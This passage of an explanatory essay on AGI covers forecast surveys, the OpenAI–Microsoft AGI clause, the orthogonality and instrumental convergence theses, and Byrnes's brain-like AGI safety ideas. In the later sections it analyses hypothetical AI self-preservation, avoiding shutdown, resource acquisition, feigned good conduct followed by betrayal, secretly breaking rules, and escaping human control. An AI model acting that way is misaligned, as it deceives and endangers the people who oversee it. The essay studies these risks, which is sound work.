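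Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They point out that respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the question about tasks. The question about occupations also came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. AI Impacts could test this by asking half the respondents the final question without the earlier ones.

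Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption, since "full automation of labor" sounds like an event in the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) read it that way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They write that full automation requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, which the survey's wording contradicts. Language models drafted most of the report, and the human researchers who checked it missed the error.

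### The same words, asked differently

The survey can produce different dates for the same definition, depending on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was to be feasible by set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, the point at which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of being feasible was 17 years away according to respondents who named years, and 34 years away according to those who gave probabilities.

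To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of years and chances, and then averaged the curves:

F(*t*) = (F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)) / *n*.

Here Fᵢ(*t*) is the chance that person *i* gives of reaching the milestone by year *t*, and *n* is the number of people. The published date is the year in which F(*t*) reaches 50%. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, their average is 50% by 2047, though neither gave that forecast. The actual individual forecasts varied widely.

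The survey also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At that rate of progress, human-level performance would be 19 years away for the median respondent. The other two methods gave 24 years for every task and 93 years for every occupation.

Forecasts also depend on who answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, found that Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Both groups answered the same question, so the definition can't explain the 44-year gap. In the 2024 survey, only about 10% of the researchers invited replied. Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey samples from. A low response rate doesn't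 necessarily bias the results, and in 2023 most groups responded at similar rates.

### Set tests and professional standards

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two well-known questions that define general AI by particular tests. The "weakly general" question requires a single system that can pass a text-only Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question about the "first general" system requires one that can pass a longer and more searching Turing test, answer a broad range of exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

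Fixed tests make it fairly easy to tell whether a forecast has come true. But a system could pass all of them and still be unable to do anyone's job, and a system that could do most jobs would not qualify until it had been tested on the Atari game. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on such criteria have shortened from about 50 years to about five, counted from 2025, even when the criteria include robotics.

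The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses a much more demanding definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports its survey from April and May 2026, which defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI's panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

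Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The panel therefore gave AGI by 2050 a chance of roughly 40% (half of 80%), and its 50% date would be later. That is well after the AI Impacts survey's date of 2042, even though the FRI left out physical work, which AI Impacts included, and asked more than a year later, after rapid progress in AI. The dates most likely differ because the FRI asked different people, with different forecasting habits, and used a different form of question.

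The FRI also made the outcome depend on opinion by asking whether most panelists would agree that AGI exists. Such questions are easy to misreport. A comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP* describes a correction to an earlier FRI report on the same panel. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panelists would say the state of AI most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario, but the report had presented this as a 23% probability of that scenario by 2030. An expert might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect about a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid.

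A small poll from October 2026 used a much looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, says the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. The poll asked about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside their original training. 22.3% said such systems already exist, 24.3% expected them within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the cumulative share passes half between 2029 and 2031.

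| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Pass four set tests, one of them a video game | August 2028 |
| Cybernews poll | Do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | Pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
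| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |

The dates span about 70 years, but not all of that spread is due to wording, because the rows also differ in who answered and when. The two AI Impacts rows are the best evidence of the effect of wording because they come from the same survey.

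### What the surveys can settle

These surveys are good evidence of how researchers use terms and how easily the wording of a question can sway them. They are weaker evidence of when AI will reach human level. The questions about tasks and occupations were nearly equivalent, yet their answers were 56 years apart, so at least one answer must be badly wrong, and probably neither comes from a careful model of how AI will develop.

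Surveying more people would not show which definition of AGI is right. Even if nine in ten researchers preferred a definition based on paid work, that would only show how they use the term. Sarma and colleagues also find that a shared definition wouldn't end the disagreement about dates. People with similar training in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

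### A contract that turned on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in how AGI was defined. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and $10 billion in 2023, as part of a total commitment of $13 billion. In return, it became OpenAI's only cloud provider and received exclusive commercial rights to the models and a share of revenue. Microsoft took in about $30 billion from the partnership between 2023 and 2025, mostly by selling computing power.

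OpenAI insisted on one exception. If its board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would immediately lose its rights to any technology developed from then on. OpenAI's stated mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and the clause was supposed to stop one company from owning something so important. But according to 虎嗅网, the contract never clearly defined AGI. OpenAI's charter defined it but did not specify how to measure "most" work.

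OpenAI also had an interest in declaring AGI early, because doing so could free it from obligations, while Microsoft had an interest in delay, because it would keep its rights until AGI was declared. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later sued it, claimed in court filings that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI.

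In 2023 the companies reportedly added a profit test with a threshold of about $100 billion. 虎嗅网 describes it as a second trigger, which would end Microsoft's exclusive rights once a system could generate that much profit. Fletcher and Khan, drawing on press reports of leaked documents, instead describe it as a condition OpenAI had to meet before it could declare AGI.

Profit is a poor measure of what a system can do, although it is easier to check than a claim about intelligence. A narrow product with no competitors might earn $100 billion, while a far more capable system might earn very little if several companies sold similar ones cheaply. Fletcher and Khan also ask what it would mean for the AI itself to "generate" a profit. They argue that if it only meant a product's income minus its costs, the clause amounted to a time limit, perhaps of about ten years judging by Microsoft's Copilot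 revenue.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed an alternative that stays closer to ability, the "economic Turing test". An AI agent passes for a job if an employer tries it out and decides to hire it without knowing it is an AI. Mann's threshold for "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This specifies the unit of measurement, which OpenAI's charter left open, but somebody would still have to run the trials.

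The companies changed the procedure in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%. OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration, but the panel would still have needed a definition to apply. In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Fletcher and Khan warn that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness, because it changes what the companies gain from a claim even when the technology hasn't changed.

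Two months later the companies removed the trigger altogether. Under the revised agreement of April 2026, Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 and the revenue share until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

When Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" in September 2026, one asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to 虎嗅网, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept, tied to the company's mission. About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company hadn't quite reached AGI, and around the same time its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put it at 80% of the way there. The commentary draws no conclusion about motives, since companies rewrite contracts for many reasons. But if OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March, the expert panel would have had to decide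 whether it was true.

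## Arguments that intelligence does not fix goals or habits

An expert panel deciding whether OpenAI had built AGI would presumably have looked at what the system could do, without needing to find out whether it got bored, enjoyed praise or feared being switched off. There are several arguments from philosophy and psychology that a human-level system could lack all of these traits, and none depends on tests of a particular machine.

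### The argument from capacity

On the simplest argument, if a human-level system can do every cognitive task that people can, it can imitate a person, because imitation is one of those tasks. It could write a jealous letter, make a typical arithmetic mistake on purpose or play chess like a ten-year-old. But it need not do any of this unless asked. Similarly, an actor who plays Othello every night knows how a jealous man talks, but he may not be jealous himself.

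Human-like behaviour on request is therefore good evidence that a system can act like a person, but poor evidence that it tends to do so unprompted. A machine that won Turing's imitation game would have shown that it can pass for a person when that is the task. It might behave quite differently when doing other work, such as bookkeeping.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar distinction about beliefs. A statement is "weakly accessible" to a system that can consider whether it is true, and "strongly accessible" to one that can also conclude that it is true. Anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but a more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that it is. Motives are similar, in that a system could work out what a homesick person will do next without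 being homesick.

This argument gives no reason to expect the system's own conduct to be strange, since the actor is still human offstage. It also assumes that a system could have the abilities without the motives. If negotiating well required caring about the outcome, for example, a machine that negotiated well would have to care about it too.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a more general claim, which he called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence runs along one axis of a graph and final goals along the other, nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent.

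The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent with this skill predicts what each plan would lead to, compares the results with its goal and picks the plan that does best. The goal is used only in the comparison. For example, a program that checks every possible delivery route can find the cheapest one. If someone reverses the sign of the costs, the same program will find the most expensive route just as well.

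Bostrom writes "more or less any" goal because he allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Nick Bostrom asks readers to picture a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us because we are used to comparing people only with other people. But their brains had the same types of cell in the same arrangement, and the two would be close neighbours in this space.

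People easily forget how small the cluster of human minds is. Bostrom quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about old science fiction magazines whose covers showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive. They treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the mind of the observer.

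An alien might be more like us than an AI would be. An alien that had evolved would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, and if it came from a social species, it might resent freeloaders. Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things, and that its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

The delivery program makes the thesis look more obvious than it is, because its goal is a separate line of code that anyone can change. In a neural network, training shapes skills and preferences together, in the same weights, so nobody can change the goal just by reversing a sign. That makes particular combinations of skills and goals harder to build, but not impossible. Bostrom says in a note that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a system a chosen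 goal.

### Would a wiser machine change its mind?

The 18th-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a system could believe every moral truth and still not care. That would count against many people's intuition that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise that counting sand is pointless, or that killing people is wrong, and adopt a better goal.

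Immanuel Kant and others disagreed with Hume, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong:

- A system might have another desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs moved it to do.
- It might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would move it.
- It might be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

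The third suggestion is the weakest, because Bostrom defines intelligence partly as skill at finding means to ends. It is hard to see how a system could have that skill without something that works like a belief about the means and a desire for the end.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from fuller notions of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man might be brilliant at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays, and so highly intelligent by Bostrom's definition.

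According to Häggström, moral insight would change an AI's goals only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave the first a 60% chance, and each of the others a 60% chance if the ones before it were true, would give all three together only about 22%. Häggström is sceptical that all three are true but doesn't rule it out.

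If the package is false, he argues, an AI would usually keep its goal even after thinking about it. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and since it still wants paperclips, it asks which goal would lead to more of them. The answer is nearly always its current goal. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched, and promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. It would then switch for the sake of the paperclips.

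The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes a final goal can stay fixed as intelligence grows, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

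Even if moral insight did work this way, it would not make a machine human-like. People often fail to do what they know they ought to do. A system that acted on every moral truth it knew would behave better than any human, or at least very differently. Häggström points out that such a system might not be good for us. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered morally, the system might have reason to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

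### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way people use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. As they reconstruct it, the argument's first premise is that AI could become far more intelligent than people and escape their control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise can be read in a way that makes it true, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

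Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier and a general. A soldier looks for a way to carry out an order, while a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. People can also question their final goals. Müller and Cannon argue that if general intelligence includes this ability, it may not be compatible with every goal.

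This objection also matters for whether a human-level system would act like a person. AGI is supposed to be general, so if the thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, it may not apply to AGI.

Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI imagine that such a program might decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. To have these thoughts, it must already be thinking about more than the board. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that it would think this way but never conclude that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

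Häggström replies that the program can consider the second kind of thought, since it can consider anything we can, but it may not accept it. One item on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For a program that cares only about Go, negative utility means winning fewer games. If the number of wins stays the same, the statement is false, and a highly intelligent program will recognize that. If "utility" means something objective instead, the argument again depends on the disputed claims about moral truth. Häggström also doubts that general intelligence contains anything beyond the instrumental kind, because he can't think of a form of reasoning that doesn't serve some goal.

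Thinking about a goal doesn't automatically lead to changing it. But Müller and Cannon can point out that people do think about their goals and sometimes change them. Häggström suggests that people do this because they don't clearly know what they want. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child later.

The paperclip argument applies to an agent with one precise goal, but training could easily produce a human-level AI with several goals that, like people's, are vague and conflicting. Such a system might change its goals as it worked out what they implied. However, Müller and Cannon's evidence comes entirely from human beings, so it shows only that one kind of general intelligence revises its goals, while the orthogonality thesis is about every kind.

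Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggested to Häggström that the two positions could be put on one scale, according to how many places a system's goals could finally settle as they change over time. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they could settle almost anywhere. If every intelligent agent discovers and obeys the same morality, they could settle in only one place. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, each of which attracts the goals that start near it. An AI would then end up with human-like goals only if these were among the resting places and its training had started it close enough to them.

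### Habits that suit a small brain

Human-like behaviour depends on ways of thinking as well as goals. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces many characteristically human ways of thinking to three limits that machines may not share.

| Limit on people | Features of human thought that it helps to explain | What a machine might do instead |
|---|---|---|
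| Time: less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime | Learning from a few examples; exploring when young and relying on what one knows later | Learn from many lifetimes of data |
| Computation: one brain of fixed power | Breaking problems into parts; rules of thumb | Plan all the way to the final goal |
| Communication: no way to copy the contents of a brain | Language, teaching, and institutions such as scientific journals | Copy what one machine has learned straight to another |

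The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take around 50 moves. They use intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first, and memorised sequences that would fit in a short booklet. Computer calculations have shown that no starting position needs more than 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. Go experts similarly find some moves by AI programs alien because they can't tell what the moves are for. Griffiths explains that such a move may have no purpose a person would recognise, and that the program chose it because it slightly improved the chances of winning many moves later.

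Limited computation can also explain some human mistakes. The usual theory of rational choice says to take the action with the best expected result, and it ignores the effort of working out which action that is. Griffiths describes a theory that includes the effort. A rational thinker chooses the line of thought *c* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

*V*(*c*) = (expected value of the action that looks best after *c*) − cost(*c*).

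More thinking usually leads to a better action but takes more time and computation, so at some point it makes sense to stop, even if the answer is still slightly wrong.

Anchoring bias seems to work like this. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number it showed. People then estimated the percentage, and those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the number was random.

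Griffiths helped develop a model of this bias, set out in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017). In the model, the person starts from the number on the wheel and repeatedly considers small changes to it, usually accepting those that make the estimate more plausible. Each change takes time, so the person makes the number of changes that minimizes the combined penalty for time and expected error.

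A simplified version with invented numbers shows why an error remains. Suppose the best estimate a woman could make from what she knows is 42%, but she starts from the wheel's 10, which is 32 points too low. Each adjustment halves the remaining error, and the time it takes is worth as much to her as 3 points of accuracy.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
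| 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

Her best choice is to stop after three adjustments and answer 38%. If the wheel had shown 74, she would have stopped at 46%. The random number changes her answer by 8 points, even though she uses her time as well as she can.

Now suppose the effort of each adjustment is equivalent to only 0.01 points. She would make 11 adjustments and end up within 0.02 points of 42%, whatever the wheel showed. In Lieder's model too, the starting number stops mattering after enough adjustments. But even with unlimited thinking, she would still not know the true percentage.

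Some experiments fit this account. Lieder reports that people adjust less when they are hurried, distracted or drunk. One study in *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences* asked people to rate pleasure in 21 scenarios. Those under time pressure took about 14 seconds over their ratings, and the others took about 18. The researchers found a significant anchoring effect only in the hurried group. The other group may still have had some bias, but the effect did depend on time, as the model predicts.

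Paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring bias when they come up with the starting number themselves, but it has usually failed to do so when the experimenter provides the number. Some psychologists concluded that the two kinds of anchoring have different causes. Lieder argues that one model can explain both. *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) concludes only that the bias "might be a signature" of making good use of limited time and thought.

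If the model is right, a machine with abundant computation has no reason to take this shortcut. It might have the bias anyway, because a habit can outlast the reason for it. People who grew up poor sometimes keep saving string after they become rich, and a machine could pick up a habit from its training, for example by learning to predict what people write.

Real machines also have limits. Computation costs money, as it did when GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, so users have a reason to prefer shorter reasoning when it is good enough. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people more when they face the same limits. His example is a space probe that has little power, receives messages slowly and must make its own decisions. But a machine's shortcuts would suit its own hardware, so a computer with little memory and fast arithmetic would probably take different shortcuts from a brain.

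Griffiths's argument is stronger for ways of thinking than for motives, because the three limits explain why people need teachers and rules of thumb but not why they fall in love or envy their neighbours.

### Different goals, similar behaviour

The arguments so far suggest that a human-level system could be very unlike a person. Another argument suggests that it might sometimes act like one for reasons of its own. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis: some things are useful for achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

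- staying in existence
- keeping one's present final goals
- becoming more intelligent and better informed
- improving technology
- acquiring resources

An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi can calculate more of them if nobody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it does not fear death or value its own survival. Money and computers would also help it, and its behaviour could look anxious and greedy from the outside.

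The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives", meaning that an advanced AI will have them unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. He points out that most people file tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. They file because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

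The difference becomes visible when circumstances change. Suppose a system has the goal of getting a theorem proved. If the theorem has a 60% chance of eventually being proved if the system keeps running and a 5% chance if it doesn't, the system has a strong reason to keep running. If an identical copy is also working on the proof, the chance without the original might be 59%, and that reason almost disappears. A person would usually still want to live even if a twin could finish their work. Bostrom similarly argues that software agents might care much more about preserving their goals than about preserving any particular copy of themselves.

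An agent can also have instrumental reasons to be friendly. One that nobody trusts will miss out on good deals, so it may have a reason to make itself value keeping its promises, and to let others check that it does. Other agents might cooperate only while doing so serves their goals. Bostrom warns that an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might treat people well until it expected to get more digits by killing them, and would then change its behaviour at once. Years of good conduct would not distinguish it from an AI that cared about people, unless someone had observed it in a situation where the two would act differently.

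Convergence has limits, most of which Bostrom describes himself. An agent that can get reliable advice may not need more intelligence, and one whose rivals already control the available resources may gain nothing by trying to expand. He mentions the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The argument also requires a system that understands its place in the world. Müller and Cannon point out that a chess program has no model of anything outside the chessboard. It does nothing to protect its electricity supply, even though it needs electricity to win.

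In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), the engineer Ali Minai argues that general intelligence needs drives of its own. Even a robot waiter, he says, would have to set many of its own goals, because nobody could foresee every situation in a restaurant. He thinks an agent without curiosity, a wish to learn and a sense of self-preservation could not succeed in a complex and dangerous world, so AGI should be modelled on animals, especially humans.

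Minai defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf", which makes self-interest part of the definition. He has good reason to say that a useful agent needs some way of generating goals, but those goals need not be self-interested. A robot waiter that wanted only to serve dinner could still learn the menu and avoid falling downstairs, because both would help it serve. Even on Minai's account, the wish for social approval and the urge to express oneself are human additions to more basic drives, so an AGI might share our self-preservation and curiosity but have no interest in being liked.

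### Possible minds and actual ones

The orthogonality thesis is plausible as a claim about what could exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum essay, criticises people who worry about AI for establishing this modest claim and then arguing as if they had shown that AI systems are likely to have alien or hostile goals. It accepts Bostrom's arguments as a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks AI is guaranteed to behave morally, but argues that conflating the two claims has led people to exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

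A vast space of possible minds doesn't show that an AI would probably be strange, though picturing one encourages that inference. If human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space, a mind picked at random would almost certainly be strange, but nobody picks minds at random. Similarly, nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but nearly all the books in a library make sense because people wrote them for other people to read.

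Bostrom mostly argues about what is possible, but he also says it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligent machine that cared only about the digits of pi than one with human-like values, because the first goal is much simpler. This is persuasive if programmers write the goal down, since they can define pi in a line and nobody has managed to define kindness. It is less persuasive for systems that acquire their dispositions through training, because training does not necessarily tend to produce goals that are short to write down.

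He also describes cases in which knowing how a system was built would help predict its motives. If its designers know how to give it a particular goal, their intentions are a guide to what it will try to do. If they build it by copying a human brain in detail, it might inherit that person's motives, although copying errors or later improvements could corrupt them. Such a copy would start out with a humanlike mind, even if very different minds are possible.

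## Innate drives, and whether an AI could be raised like a child

Developers might copy only the way a brain learns, rather than the whole brain. Byrnes expects the result to have a person's abilities without a person's inclinations. If he is right, raising such a system like a child would not make it act like a person.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, takes up more than 90% of the brain. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, takes up the rest. It comes mostly from the genes and supplies innate drives, for example by making eating rewarding when one is hungry and making pain unpleasant. Asterisk's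 *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* gives a similar account and compares the cortex to an untrained neural network.

For example, a toddler who finds sugar rewarding discovers that a kitchen cupboard contains biscuits, and comes to want the cupboard open. She learned to want this, but she wouldn't have without the inherited reward for sugar.

Recent surveys of brain cells fit this division. They find the greatest variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but largely repeat similar units. We would expect this pattern if evolution had built many specialized circuits for drives and a general-purpose system for learning. But the division remains controversial, and Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists think more is innate than he does.

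*Response to Blake Richards* illustrates the difference between learning and reward with AlphaZero, a program that becomes superhuman at board games by playing against itself. It looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing moves, that gives the highest expected reward R:

π* = arg max E[R | π].

If the reward function R is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the program learns to play chess. Byrnes says the same program with a different reward function would learn suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces, and would play it at a superhuman level too.

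Byrnes applies this to people. If researchers found out how the Learning Subsystem works and built a machine that learned equally well, the machine could master whatever people can, so it would be human-level. But it would also need a reward function, and its builders could choose any they liked. On his account, people are friendly, lazy and loyal to their tribe because of the particular rewards their brains supply. A machine with different rewards would have no reason to develop these traits, so it would not be human-like.

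Byrnes imagines a developer, Alice, who rewards her AI for satisfying its curiosity and for every increase in her bank balance. No human drive resembles the second reward. The AI would also not need some human drives, such as the desire for revenge. People sometimes pursue revenge even when it wrecks all their other plans, which suggests to him that they didn't learn it as a useful strategy.

This argument works for revenge, but a machine might need some other human drives to learn well. Byrnes has suggested that a powerful learner would need curiosity and a drive to pay attention to people and their speech, since otherwise it might devote itself to studying how pebbles are distributed. A human-level machine could therefore share a few of our drives and lack most of the others.

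### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes has spent years trying to identify the innate rewards that make people kind. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) concentrates on two. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. Approval Reward does the same for the friend's feelings about oneself. If Zoe enjoys Bob's company, Bob finds her pleasure rewarding, so he wants her to like him.

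Bob also comes to feel this reward when Zoe is absent and he only imagines her reaction. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that this explains why most people take pride in following social rules even when nobody is watching. This reward also helps people carry out long plans. Someone saving up for a car can feel proud of it today, without waiting three months for the reward.

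He thinks a programmer couldn't get the same result by pressing a reward button whenever a robot was seen following the rules. The robot would come to want people to see it following them, but it could still break them in secret. Approval Reward depends on Bob's own thoughts, including what he thinks Zoe would say if she knew everything, so secrecy protects him less.

Both rewards reverse for people Bob regards as enemies, so he enjoys their suffering and wants to provoke them. Byrnes would leave these reversed versions out of an AI if he could.

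His theory is still speculative. He proposes a circuit in the hypothalamus that would produce these rewards, but the groups of cells it would need are hypothetical. The theory explains a lot of familiar behaviour, which is some evidence for it, but he knew about that behaviour when he devised it. He also claims that an AI that learns by reinforcement will have nothing like Approval Reward unless its programmers put it in, which they don't yet know how to do. This claim depends less on the details of the theory. He considers language models a separate case, because they pick up some of the same behaviour by imitating people.

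### How copying human drives could fail

An obvious response is to give the machine human social drives. Byrnes considers this a promising starting point, but he doesn't want to copy all of them, because developers wouldn't want an AI with teenage angst or bloodlust. The same drives might also produce different behaviour in a machine that had no human body, had not grown up in a human culture and thought much faster than people.

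Sympathy Reward alone could be disastrous, because a powerful AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everybody to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AI proud of respecting other people's wishes, as most people are. *Notes on technical alignment* discusses three ways the two rewards together could still fail.

The AI might care about the wrong things. Byrnes thinks people recognise who deserves sympathy partly through innate responses to faces, speech, touch and ways of walking. These responses reliably include family members and exclude bacteria, but people disagree about flies. A machine that responded to badly chosen cues might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria. It might also care so much about teddy bears that it spent resources people needed on them.

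The AI's good behaviour might also depend on other people's power. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it might see no chance of getting caught. Byrnes presents the problem as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist points out that Byrnes doesn't mind annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right, which suggests that he is honest mainly because he takes pride in it rather than because he fears disapproval. Byrnes concludes that some virtues could survive a huge imbalance of power, but not automatically.

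Finally, the wish to produce pleasure might overcome the wish to behave well. An AI that respected social norms could slowly change them until people accepted a future devoted only to bliss. The optimist replies that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and object. He adds that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm everything else and an extremely weak one would have no effect, so some strength in between should have an effect without taking over. Even if so, the behaviour at that strength might not be good or might not last, and the optimist admits that nobody knows the right setting.

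Byrnes's favourite plan is to build an AI with modified human drives and the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". The AI would study the dangers of superhuman AI and tell people what it found. He expects the plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. He assumes an unusually bad starting point, in which one group already has a brain-like AI that cares nothing for people, and other groups will soon have their own. His pessimism may therefore not apply to a world with more time.

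### Reward and architecture

A commenter under *Response to Blake Richards* objected that whether a system is dangerous depends much more on its architecture than on its reward function. The commenter claimed to be able to design an agent that would earn a great deal of reward under any reward function Byrnes chose and also destroy the world. The commenter also argued that some architectures would be useful with the right reward function and harmless with any other.

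Byrnes agreed that nobody can predict an agent's behaviour from its reward function alone. But he had already specified the architecture, because he was asking what a system that learns like a brain would do with various rewards. He added that it is easy to design a harmless agent if it can be very weak. Designing one that was powerful enough to count as AGI and harmless whatever its reward would solve the whole problem of AI safety, and he doubted that the commenter had such a design.

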